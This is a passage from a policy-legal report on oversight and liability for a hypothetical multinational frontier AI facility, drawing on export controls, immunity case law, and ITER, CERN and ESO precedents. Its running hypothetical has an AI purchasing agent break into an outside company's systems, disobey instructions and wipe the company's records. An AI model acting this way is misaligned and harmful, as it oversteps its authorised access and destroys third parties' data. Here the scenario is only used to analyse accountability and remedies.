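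An international organisation fits neither category well. One could argue that a joint facility is several public authorities acting together, since governments could otherwise escape the convention by pooling their work. The article does not settle the point. It excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. Much of a frontier facility's work might therefore fall outside the convention either way.

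The convention is not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but by late October only the EU had ratified. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At least four more are therefore needed, and the EU's does not count towards the three because it is not a member. Once in force, the convention will bind the states that ratify it but not the organisation they create. It may be most useful to a joint facility before then, by giving a host that has ratified it a reason to insist on oversight clauses in the host agreement.

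### US export controls

A country that neither hosts the facility nor belongs to the organisation can still affect it through the facility's suppliers. The United States has the most influence of this kind because American companies design most of the advanced chips a frontier facility would buy.

The newest US rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Under this rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, a seller needs an export licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to certain foreign-linked entities. The rule covers entities with their headquarters, or their parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

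The condition stays with the chips after the sale. If a data centre starts serving such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds three details that matter for a facility with several sites:

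- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model that scores roughly 15,800 each, so any frontier facility would be far above it.
- Data centres that share work over a network count together. If the organisation ran its sites in States B and C as one system, it could not stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.
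- Building a US chip into a foreign-made server does not remove the control, however small the American share of the machine.

The rule would hardly affect a facility that serves only European states, but it would matter a great deal if China were a member and Chinese universities used the chips. Even a small share of a frontier facility's capacity could exceed the limit. The intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai might need a licence for its own chips, wherever it put them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that, since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any entity with its headquarters in China, including its offices abroad. A treaty body could try to argue that it is outside the new rule, because the bureau's summary refers to "companies". However, few chip suppliers would ship on the basis of that argument, and the bureau's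 detailed explanation refers more broadly to an "entity".

A site's location can also trigger a licence requirement. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. An international organisation would not qualify. The bureau also warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls, which gives a host government its own reason to watch the facility's customers.

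Moving chips between sites can be harder than buying new ones. In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy on direct exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, subject to conditions that include independent testing in the United States. But Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the bureau still by default refuses applications to send these chips to China from a third country. An organisation with spare H200s in State B probably couldn't move them to a Chinese site, even if Nvidia could get a licence to sell new ones there.

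Model weights are easier to move. The November rule formally repealed most of a January 2025 regulation that was never enforced and would have created a specific export control on some weights. The operator therefore needs no licence under that provision to copy weights from State B to State C, although other controls on technology may still apply. The rule is interim, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the thresholds could change.

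Immunity would be little help against export controls, because the bureau can penalise the supplier. Even if no American official visited the site, the organisation could lose access to replacement chips because the supplier stopped shipping, and it would have nobody it could usefully sue.

### American cloud companies

If a facility rents servers from an American company, US authorities may also be able to obtain its data from that company. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data covered by a valid order if the data is in the provider's "possession, custody, or control", whether the server is in the United States or in State B. An investigator could use such an order to ask for the agent's logs or a stored copy of the weights, and the order would go to the cloud company without passing through State B's courts.

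The organisation could object that the files are inviolable archives. This objection would be strong in the United States if the President had granted the organisation protection under a 1945 statute that makes international organisations' archives inviolable. Without that protection or a treaty with the United States, the cloud company might have to break either US law or the law of the country where its server is located.

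Encryption helps if the organisation alone holds the keys, because the provider can then hand over only unreadable files. It works better for stored logs than for a running model, since the chips normally need the weights decrypted. If the organisation owns the machines, laws can no longer reach it through a cloud company, but they can still reach it through the chip supplier.

### Three ways to close the gap

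The simplest fix is a treaty clause requiring the organisation to follow the host's AI law, much as ITER must follow French nuclear safety law. Hosting in States B and C would cause little conflict because the EU's AI Act applies in both. If one host were in the EU and another outside it, the organisation might have to follow different rules for the same model. The partners would also have to accept any AI law the host's parliament passed later, even a ban on large training runs. The clause would achieve little unless it also let the host's regulator enter the facility and waived the organisation's immunity from fines and shutdown orders.

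Adopting the EU AI Act word for word would also copy its gaps. A better clause would apply the duties in Article 55 to every sufficiently powerful model in the facility, whether or not the organisation had released it.

The organisation could instead write equivalent rules of its own and appoint an independent regulator to enforce them. This would protect the partners from changes in one host's law and allow a single set of rules at every site. CERN's data rules are a partial example, but they rely on an internal adviser who cannot overrule the organisation's director. The EU's arrangement for its own institutions is closer. They have a separate data protection law, and the AI Act makes the European Data Protection Supervisor, rather than national authorities, responsible for the AI systems they use. An AI facility's regulator would need similar independence, access to logs and weights, and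 the power to order a pause. It would also have to hear complaints from outsiders such as the company in State D. However, this new body would need scarce technical staff and, like the governing council, would depend on governments with a stake in the facility's results.

States could instead negotiate a list of the host laws that apply, naming the articles and the authority that enforces each one. The list would make the applicable laws clear at signing, but it would soon be out of date. The EU amended its AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, adding a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, effective from 2 December 2026, which a list from 2025 would have missed. The treaty could let a committee update the list, although any member with a veto could then block the addition of a law it opposed.

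The independent regulator looks like the best fit for a facility whose hosts have different legal systems, while adopting host law is cheaper and quicker where every site is in the EU. None of these clauses would bind the United States, so an organisation that depends on American chips would need US export licences, or an agreement with Washington about which members may use the compute, before it built the data centres.

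## How courts treat claims against international organisations

Even if a host's AI law covers the facility, the company in State D will get no compensation unless someone can make the organisation pay. The main court rulings concern agency workers, victims of peacekeeping operations and people living near a power plant that an international lender helped finance, so any conclusion drawn from them about the wiped inventory is an inference.

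### Reasonable alternatives to a court

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers employed by outside firms, worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany, from 1977. When their contracts ended in 1990, they sued the agency in the German labour courts, arguing that a German law on temporary work had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the courts dismissed the case.

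The men then complained that Germany had denied them their right to a court under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. It accepted that immunity protects organisations from interference by individual governments, but considered it important whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. It found that they could have gone to the agency's independent Appeals Board for staff disputes or claimed damages from the firms that had hired them out. The board might not have accepted the men as staff, but the court thought that was for the board to decide. After about eight years of litigation, the men still had no ruling on whether they had been employees.

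A staff appeals board would not help the company in State D. If the AI organisation offered outsiders nothing else, the company could cite this judgment to argue that a European court should refuse immunity. Belgium's Court of Cassation accepted a similar argument in 2009, when it let a former employee sue the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because the internal appeals board was not independent enough.

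### Claims with no alternative

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town the UN Security Council had declared a safe area, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. A lightly armed Dutch battalion serving under the UN failed to stop them. Relatives of the dead sued the UN and the Netherlands in the Dutch courts, which held that the UN had absolute immunity. The relatives then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they had no other way to bring their claim against the UN.

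In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that no alternative remedy existed but upheld the UN's immunity anyway. It reasoned that letting national courts judge a peace operation set up by the Security Council would interfere with the UN's central task. The accusation of genocide did not change this. Papa, a professor of international law in Rome, argues that the judges should have interpreted the UN's immunity in line with human rights, which could have led them to require an alternative remedy.

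The company in State D could argue that the 1999 judgment is the closer precedent, because a data centre that buys supplies is not a Security Council operation. The organisation would reply that, since 2013, the lack of an alternative remedy has not been enough on its own to defeat immunity.

American judges reached a similar result over the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in October 2010. Victims sued the UN in New York. They said that it had brought in peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was common, without testing them, and that sewage from their base had polluted the river system that supplied tens of thousands of people with water. They argued that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private disputes, as the 1946 UN convention requires.

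In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the argument that the UN's immunity depends on offering a settlement procedure. The convention's text contains no such condition. It names one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and the judges inferred that there were no others. The UN never appeared in court, but the US government argued for immunity on its behalf, and the judges gave the government's reading of the treaty great weight.

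In December 2016 the UN apologised to Haitians and proposed a $400 million package that included help for victims, according to Atlanta Black Star. The money was to come from voluntary contributions. Two months later, the Jamaica Observer's *UN Haiti cholera fund fails to draw pledges* (2017) reported that the fund had raised only 2% of the target. The UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) lists total contributions of $21.9 million, about 5% of the target, nearly half of it from the US aid agency. The fund paid the money to UN bodies such as UNICEF rather than directly to families, and had 56 cents left at the end of 2025.

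### Organisations with the same immunity as governments

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They said that the plant had damaged their land, air and water, and that the IFC had failed to enforce its own environmental conditions.

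The outcome of Jam v. IFC depended on a 1945 US statute that gives international organisations "the same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them in US courts over commercial activities. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that organisations covered by the statute have only the narrower, modern immunity. A treaty or an organisation's charter can still give it broader immunity, as the 1946 convention does for the UN.

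The villagers still lost when the case returned to the lower courts. A judge dismissed it in 2020 because the complaint was essentially about conduct in India, which fell outside the statute's exception for commercial activity in the United States. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, so the villagers received no compensation from the lawsuit.

### Who is responsible under international law

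Immunity determines whether a national court can hear a claim, while the separate law of responsibility determines who has broken international law and must repair the damage. In 2011 the International Law Commission set out articles on the responsibility of international organisations, which courts use even though they are not a treaty.

An organisation is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and that breaches an international obligation binding on it. Attribution would probably be the easier condition for State D to meet. An organisation answers for its organs and agents, where an "agent" is a person or entity through whom it acts. Whether software fits that definition is debatable, but a tribunal may not need to decide. The organisation's staff put the AI purchasing agent to work, so the tribunal could treat it as their tool, much like a vehicle. An organisation also answers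 for staff who exceed their authority or ignore instructions while doing its work. By analogy, it should not escape responsibility by showing that the AI agent disobeyed its instructions.

A breach would be harder to show. Deleting a company's records may well be unlawful under State D's own law, but that does not make it a breach of international law. State D would have to identify a duty that the organisation owed it, such as a duty to respect its sovereignty, and show that a break-in at a private company violated that duty. Governments disagree about whether such hacking is a breach even when a state carries it out.

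Under the 2011 articles, the conduct of staff whom a state lends to an organisation is attributable to whichever of the two has "effective control" over it. Dutch courts applied this standard in the Srebrenica cases, as Ryngaert (2017) explains, and the victims' relatives had more success against the Netherlands than against the UN.

The Dutch Supreme Court's *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019) sets out how responsibility for the Dutch battalion at Srebrenica shifted over a few days. The battalion acted for the UN until the town fell. After the UN and the Netherlands decided to evacuate the refugees, the Dutch government had effective control over the battalion. The court held that the Dutch soldiers acted wrongly when they failed to offer about 350 men the choice of staying hidden in the UN compound. It estimated that the men would have had a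 10% chance of escaping, so the Netherlands had to pay 10% of their relatives' losses.

Widows received €15,000 and other relatives €10,000. Detektor (2024), a Bosnian news site, reported that a Dutch commission had made 2,337 payments for 611 victims, including men who were not on the original list. The foundation that brought the case represented about 6,000 surviving relatives (Ryngaert and Spijkers, 2019), so many of them probably received nothing.

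In the four-state example, suppose the engineers in State A were civil servants on loan from its government. If a minister there ordered them to keep the purchasing agent running after the first warning, State A might be responsible for what followed. Under the same rule, State B, as host, could become responsible for any further damage if its officials took over the site and began directing the system themselves.

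Membership alone does not make a state responsible for an organisation's wrongs. A member is responsible if it knowingly helps the organisation commit a wrong, directs or coerces it to do so, or uses it to get around one of the state's own obligations. A member is also responsible if it accepts responsibility towards the injured party or leads that party to rely on its responsibility. An ordinary vote in the governing council would not be enough to make a member responsible.

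### Eviction and obstruction

After the break-in, State B might want the facility off its territory, or might make the facility's work impossible. Two advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice deal with a host state's duties in such situations. They do not bind states, but they carry great weight.

The first concerned the World Health Organization's regional office in Alexandria. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, Arab governments wanted to move the office to Jordan. The host agreement allowed either side to end it with two years' notice if talks on revising it failed, but Egypt and other states disagreed about whether this clause covered a move. In 1980 the Court advised that, whichever reading was right, the organisation and Egypt had to consult in good faith about whether and how to move the office, and arrange any move in an orderly way that did as little harm as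 possible to the organisation's work and to Egypt. The side that wanted the move had to give reasonable notice, but the Court did not set a period. The office stayed in Egypt.

These duties bind both State B and the AI organisation. State B could not evict the organisation overnight, and the organisation should not abandon the site without consulting State B, even if it could copy the weights to State C in an afternoon. How much notice is reasonable depends on the circumstances, so State B could argue for much less than two years if the facility had become dangerous.

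The second opinion, from October 2025, concerned a government that obstructed an organisation's work. Israel's parliament had passed laws that banned UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, from operating on territory Israel considers its own and banned Israeli officials from dealing with the agency. The Court advised that Israel must cooperate with the UN in good faith, respect the inviolability of UN premises and property even during armed conflict, and help relief supplies reach people in Gaza. Israel rejected the opinion.

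Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, reports that the International Law Commission modelled its draft guideline on immunity on the Court's wording. But the 2025 opinion relied heavily on the UN Charter and the law of military occupation, and an AI organisation could invoke neither. If State B told its officials to stop issuing visas or customs papers to the facility, the organisation would have to rely on its host agreement and the general duty of good faith.

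### Suing the organisation

The company's chances in court depend mostly on where it sues.

| Court | Is the organisation immune? | Could the company collect? |
|---|---|---|
| State A or B | Yes, unless an exception or waiver applies or the judges find that the company has no reasonable alternative | Only if the organisation also gives up the immunity of its property |
| State D, as a member | Usually yes, under the members' treaty | Same as in A or B |
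| State D, as a non-member | Perhaps not, because customary law is unsettled | Only from assets in State D or another country without an immunity treaty |

The company would do best if State D had never joined the organisation. The organisation might argue that it does not legally exist in a country outside its treaty, but an English case suggests that a court could reject this argument. Reinisch (2025), in *Third report on the settlement of disputes*, a study for the International Law Commission, describes how the Arab Monetary Fund sued its former director in England, although the United Kingdom had not joined the fund. The House of Lords allowed the claim because the fund had legal personality under the law of another state. The case concerned an organisation's right to sue, but the company could use the same reasoning to name the AI organisation as a defendant.

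Because the organisation's servers are immune from seizure in States B and C, the company should look for money elsewhere. If a business in State D licenses the organisation's models, a court there might order the business to pay the licence fees it owes the organisation to the company instead, until the debt is settled.

The result would be harder to predict if State D were the United States. An AI body that the President had not designated under the 1945 statute would need some other basis for immunity. A designated body would have the same immunity as a foreign government. The company could then rely on a US rule that allows claims over an act abroad if the act is connected with commercial activity and has a "direct effect" in the United States. The Indian villagers could not use this rule because their injuries were in India. Buying supplies is commercial activity, and the company lost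 its records in the United States, but the organisation would answer that the claim is about a computer break-in, not a purchase.

The company would be less likely to succeed with an ordinary claim for wrongful damage. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia's government had infected his computer with spyware. The exception to immunity for such claims requires the whole wrong to take place in the United States, and the judges found that part of it had happened abroad. The organisation could argue the same here because the AI agent was running in State B.

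### Suing the host, the members or a contractor

State B has immunity in State D's courts for its acts of government, so the company would probably have to sue State B in State B's own courts. It could argue that officials supervised the facility carelessly. State B would reply that the host agreement barred its inspectors from entering, and the company would then need to show that officials could lawfully have acted but did not. The Srebrenica relatives won because Dutch soldiers were present and under Dutch control, but the final ruling came 24 years after the massacre.

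The company could also sue the member governments as the organisation's owners. Creditors tried this after the International Tin Council, which states had created to stabilise tin prices, ran out of money in 1985. The House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person and that English law did not make its members liable for its debts. The governments later paid £182.5 million to settle the claims, far less than the creditors had sought. Unless the AI organisation's treaty made the members liable, the company could expect a similar ruling, and the governments might face less political pressure to settle than they did in the tin case.

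A contractor is easier to sue than the organisation because it has no immunity. In the 1999 judgment, the European Court of Human Rights counted claims against private firms among the remedies open to Waite and Kennedy. The company in State D would have to prove that a contractor was at fault. For example, a software firm might have set up the purchasing agent with no limit on which outside systems it could enter. A small firm might not be able to pay for the damage, but its contract might require the organisation to reimburse it. If no contractor was involved in the agent's work, the company has no such claim.

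### A claim by State D's government

State D could take up the company's case itself, a practice called diplomatic protection. Belgium used it to obtain a lump-sum settlement from the UN in 1965 for citizens whom peacekeepers had harmed in the Congo in the early 1960s. Reinisch notes that Switzerland, Greece, Luxembourg and Italy negotiated compensation for their citizens over the next two years. Haiti's government never negotiated compensation for the cholera victims, which Reinisch's sources attribute to its instability and dependence on international aid. The company would need a government that was willing to press its claim and did not rely on the organisation, for instance for access to its models.

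If talks failed, State D could not sue the organisation at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes only between states. It would need an agreement to arbitrate. The European Space Agency's rules include one that lets any member take a dispute over damage caused by the agency to an international tribunal. A similar clause would give State D a forum only if it were a member of the AI organisation.

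State D could instead bring a claim against State B. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

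This claim would depend heavily on when State B learned of the break-in. If it learned only after the agent had wiped the records, it could hardly have prevented the damage. State D would have a better case if it had warned State B while the agent was still active and State B had not even called the organisation. Under the 1949 ruling, State D would still have to show that the break-in violated its own rights, and the Court could hear the case only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction.

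### Compensation from the organisation

The company's simplest option is to send the organisation a claim and ask it to pay. The UN's record shows what can go wrong when an organisation handles such claims itself. According to Reinisch, the UN's model agreement for peacekeeping missions provides for standing claims commissions, but none seems to have been set up. Instead, local boards made up entirely of UN staff review claims and make unpublished recommendations. Since 1998, claimants have normally had six months to apply, and compensation has been capped at $50,000.

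Arbitration is possible, but an outsider seldom has a contract that requires it, so it usually depends on the UN agreeing after the damage has happened, which the UN rarely does. In one case it agreed to arbitrate with Starways, a British company that had lost an aircraft during the Congo operation. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the company had changed its name and transferred its interest to someone else.

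An organisation can also decide that a claim falls outside its procedure. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the Haitian claims because they would involve a review of "political and policy matters". An AI organisation could give the same reason for refusing claims about its decision to let agents work without close supervision.

The International Law Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would improve on this. Fife explains that their duty to provide a settlement procedure is broader than the one in the 1946 convention, which covers only disputes over contracts and other private-law matters. The procedure must be effective and must not amount to a denial of justice. It could be arbitration or, for some disputes, an ombudsperson. The guidelines also ask the parties to take account of any disparity between them, which would help a small company facing an organisation with 25 governments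 behind it. However, they do not require an organisation to waive immunity. Governments and organisations can still comment on the draft before the Commission takes it up for a second reading.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, shares sensitive personal data across borders, so its mistakes can harm people who have never dealt with it. An independent commission checks whether its files follow its rules. Its headquarters agreement with France also provides for arbitration of any dispute with a private party. The family of INTERPOL's former president used this right in 2019. The tribunal issued an award in 2021, but the contents of the award are not public.

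### Insurance, a claims tribunal or an advance waiver

Compulsory insurance could get victims paid without a lawsuit against the organisation. An insurer has no immunity, so the treaty could let victims claim from it directly. However, an insurer normally pays only when its client is legally liable, and it may argue that liability has not been established if no court can hear the case against the organisation. The treaty should therefore make the organisation liable for damage by its AI systems whether or not anyone was careless, and forbid the insurer to rely on the organisation's immunity. European law on nuclear accidents already combines no-fault liability with compulsory insurance.

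The size of the risk is the harder problem. One faulty agent could damage thousands of companies in the same hour. Insurers would probably cap their payouts, so member governments would have to agree in advance to cover losses above the cap.

A claims tribunal would be open to companies in every country, including non-members. It could also order the organisation to hand over the agent's logs, which an insurer or a court in State D might never obtain. The UN's failure to set up claims commissions suggests that the tribunal should exist before the data centres start operating. The treaty could enforce this by making the organisation's immunity depend on the tribunal. In the Haiti case, the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted that treaty and contract drafters often create conditions with phrases such as "provided that". If the AI organisation were immune "provided that"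 an independent tribunal was open to claimants, a court could hear the case whenever no such tribunal was open.

An advance waiver of immunity would let ordinary courts hear claims over damage by AI systems, but vague promises are not enough. In *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, cholera victims argued that the UN had expressly waived its immunity by repeatedly accepting liability for damage peacekeepers caused outside "operational necessity". The American courts dismissed their case.

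A waiver can also lapse when a new organisation replaces the one that gave it. The European Space Agency's predecessor had agreed that German courts could hear certain staff disputes, and Waite and Kennedy tried to rely on that waiver against the agency. Two German courts held that the waiver did not bind the agency because it was a new organisation. The AI body's waiver should therefore name the claims and courts it covers, apply to any successor, and allow claimants to seize at least some property.

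A tribunal with compulsory insurance would help the company in State D most. An advance waiver of immunity could then be narrow, letting courts enforce the tribunal's awards only against a bank account that the members had funded before the facility opened. The servers and weights would remain immune. The treaty would have to oblige the members to replenish the account after each payment, because voluntary contributions like those the Haiti fund relied on might not come.

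## How multinational science facilities are overseen by members and host regulators

A claims tribunal could compensate the company in State D, but only after the agent had wiped its records. Regulators and the organisation's own supervisors are responsible for preventing the damage. A host regulator has already intervened at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. The ITER organisation has immunity, but in January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let it begin a central stage of assembly.

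### French law inside an immune organisation

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, is ITER's founding treaty. Article 12 gives the organisation the immunities in each member's territory that it needs for its work. Article 14 requires it to observe French law on public and workplace health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear substances, the environment and protection from malicious acts. Under Article 12(4), immunity does not reduce this duty.

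CERN must also cooperate with its hosts on safety, but Article 14 of the ITER Agreement goes further by including licensing. A licence applicant must prove its plans are safe, so the regulator can intervene without first catching the organisation breaking a rule. Article 7 makes ITER's director-general responsible for safety and for obtaining permits. It also forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but "without prejudice to Article 14", which allows for orders from the French safety regulator.

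Article 14 of the ITER Agreement does not waive the organisation's immunity from lawsuits, and the treaty does not set out what France could do if the organisation ignored a safety order. ITER has cooperated so far, so its record is a poor guide to how a host state would deal with an organisation that refused to comply.

### From licence to hold point

The ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026) describes the licensing steps. In 2010 ITER submitted a preliminary safety report, which went to a public inquiry and a group of experts. A government decree authorised the facility in November 2012. A year later the regulator, then called ASN and now ASNR, set technical requirements that included hold points, stages that ITER may not begin without the regulator's approval.

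The 2012 decree approved ITER's design. Perrier, who heads ITER's safety and quality department, explains in *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022) that hold points let the regulator check that ITER has built what it designed.

The disputed hold point covers the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine in which magnets will confine extremely hot gas inside a metal vacuum vessel made of nine sectors. ITER may lower the sectors into the assembly pit, but it may not start welding them together until the regulator agrees, because the regulator considers welding irreversible.

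ITER asked for approval in February 2021. Almost a year later, ASN refused in a three-page letter, ASN's *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022). Its main reasons were technical:

- ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum allowed for in the design. Its radiation maps also failed to account properly for materials that gradually become radioactive, so they did not show that workers' exposure would stay within limits.
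- The radiation shielding was still at the design stage. Shielding is heavy, and ITER's model of the concrete slab under the machine left out recent changes in weight. The slab, which is 120 metres long, had already come away from some of its earthquake bearings.
- ITER had reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release. Resolving them might mean redesigning systems attached to the vessel.
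- The first two vessel sectors had the wrong dimensions, so the planned methods for welding them and checking the welds might not work.

These problems were connected because thicker shielding protects workers but puts more weight on the slab. ASN therefore recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, and asked for a new application based on the finished design. It urged ITER to avoid hard-to-reverse work on the faulty sectors until then.

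### What the refusal changed

A month after the letter, Perrier wrote that the refusal had not affected the assembly schedule and that ITER aimed to provide key answers by mid-2022. That was too optimistic. ITER lowered the first sector into the pit in May 2022 but had to remove it for repairs in 2023, according to ASN's report for that year.

The regulator was only one cause of the delay. Corrosion had also begun to crack cooling pipes on the vessel's heat shields. In World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said that the sector had to be removed to repair them. ITER would have had to stop even if ASN had approved the welding, and the repair would probably have been much harder once the sectors were joined.

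In 2024 ITER presented a new plan that replaces beryllium, a toxic metal, with tungsten on the vessel's inner wall and divides the experiments into phases. The machine will start with ordinary hydrogen and deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and only later use radioactive tritium. Research is provisionally due to start in 2034, and the first phase with tritium in 2039. The safety case, the documented argument that the machine is safe, will follow the same phases, and what engineers learn in one phase will go into the safety case for the next. ASNR reports that ITER proposed this because it had difficulty making a conclusive case for the machine's whole lifetime.

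In April 2026, thirteen months after ITER asked, the regulator also removed ITER's vacuum vessel from the French legal category of nuclear pressure equipment (ASNR, *Décision nº 2026-DC-042*, 2026). The category comes from fission reactors, where pressure is the main load, but ITER's vessel has to withstand much larger magnetic forces (Nuclear News, *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation*, 2026). ITER must instead define its own safety requirements for the vessel, draw on recognised codes and have an approved outside body check the manufacturing and installation.

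Assembly has since sped up. ITER installed the sixth of the nine modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the seventh on 25–26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). ITER still needs ASNR's approval to weld the vessel and planned to apply for it in 2026.

ASNR also inspected the site five times in 2025. After each visit it publishes a letter with its findings, and ITER has to reply in writing. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 3 décembre 2025* (2025) went out 20 days after the inspection. That visit covered, among other things, a suspected fraud that ITER itself had detected in the manufacture of safety-related supports. For the year overall, ASNR concluded that ITER was not paying enough attention to the combined effect of its many design changes.

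### Two regulators at CERN

ITER has one host state. CERN has two, France and Switzerland, so it is closer to the AI organisation in the four-state example. *Licensing procedure for LHC* (Roy, 2007) reports that the French regulator led the licensing of the Large Hadron Collider, while the Swiss authorities received information and followed the process closely. Roy, who worked at CERN, described the Swiss as "usually more pragmatic and less doctrinal" than the French.

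CERN had separate agreements with France and Switzerland, so different rules could apply to the same activity. CERN's safety unit found this increasingly difficult to manage because CERN operates as a single facility. In November 2010, the three signed a joint agreement on radiation protection and safety, which replaced the older ones and took effect in September 2011. The joint agreement also gave the two countries' regulators a formal framework for monitoring CERN, according to ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010).

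ASN, for France, and the Federal Office of Public Health, for Switzerland, share oversight of CERN, partly through joint inspections. Neither country's law applies in full. Article 1 of the text that CERN put to its Council requires "best practice", taking into account both hosts' laws, European directives and international standards.

This spares CERN from conflicting instructions, but it gives the regulators less power than ASNR has over ITER. "Best practice" is more open to argument than a numerical limit in a licence, and the request to suspend work mentioned in the draft is weaker than ASNR's power to withhold approval.

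### The European Southern Observatory and Chile

ITER and CERN agreed with their hosts on who would supervise safety. The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile for a group of European countries, had no such agreement on land claims or labour rights, and both led to a public dispute in the 1990s.

ESO's immunity came from a 1963 treaty with Chile. In 1988 the Chilean government gave ESO a mountain, Paranal, for the Very Large Telescope. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the heirs of Juan Latorre, a nineteenth-century admiral, sued in 1993, claiming that they owned part of the land. ESO declined to take part in the case beyond invoking its immunity, because it regarded past ownership as an internal Chilean matter.

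On 20 March 1995 a Chilean court in Antofagasta ordered construction at Paranal to stop, and eight days later the Supreme Court decided to enforce the order. On 30 March a court official and police officers forced their way onto the site, according to ESO's *Violation of International Law on Paranal* (1995). ESO said it had neither given permission for the entry nor agreed it with the Chilean government.

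The branches of a host state can therefore act independently of each other. State B's ministers might keep their promise to stay out of the data centre, but a State B judge might still send in the police. To prevent this, the host agreement should have force in State B's domestic law, and the government should be obliged to defend the organisation's immunity in court.

ESO and Chile signed a supplementary agreement on 18 April 1995, less than three weeks after the forced entry. They had been negotiating since at least 1994, so the entry did not cause the agreement, though it may have hastened it. ESO agreed to include freedom of association and collective bargaining in its employment rules for Chilean staff, and Chilean astronomers gained a guaranteed share of telescope time. Immunity at Paranal was still in dispute, and ESO warned that its continued presence in Chile depended on it. Chile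 published the agreement as law in its official gazette in May 1997, according to NRAO, the American radio astronomy observatory, and ESO built the telescope at Paranal.

As a compromise on labour terms, ESO wrote principles that mattered to its Chilean staff into its own rules, so it still largely decided how to apply them. An AI organisation could do the same with a host's employment rules, but this approach would be a weak way to control a dangerous model because nobody outside the organisation would check compliance.

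### Oversight by the members

Host regulators deal mainly with hazards on their own territory. Money, management and staff complaints are usually matters for the organisation's own bodies.

At ITER, the director-general proposes a budget and a project plan to the Council, which meets twice a year and has up to four representatives from each member. The Council must agree unanimously to set the total budget, change how members share the cost, appoint the director-general or waive immunity. For most other decisions, including the annual budget, it seeks consensus and, if that fails, holds a vote weighted by contribution. Europe pays 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the other six members pays 9.1%. Decisions related to Article 14 also need the agreement of Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, which represents the host side.

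After ITER spends money, a Financial Audit Board with one person from each member checks the accounts. Every two years, the Council also appoints an outside assessor to examine management's performance. The assessor has full access to staff and records, but the Council decides what the assessment covers, so it could leave out awkward questions.

ITER has a separate line of control for safety. An independent nuclear safety section checks the work of the project teams, deals with the French nuclear safety regulator, ASNR, and carries out its own inspections. Safety inspectors also check suppliers abroad, because French rules make the organisation responsible for every level of subcontractor. In 2025 they inspected companies in Italy, India and the United States, and a Russian supplier remotely. A health and safety committee gives its opinion on the annual safety report.

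An outside tribunal can hear staff disputes, as the International Labour Organization's tribunal does for CERN. Such a tribunal could protect an engineer who lost their job for reporting a dangerous AI model.

| Body | Answers to | Independent of management? | Can it stop an unsafe stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER Council | Member governments | Yes, but its members pay for the project and want results | Yes |
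| Financial Audit Board | Council | Yes | No |
| Management assessor | Council | Yes | No |
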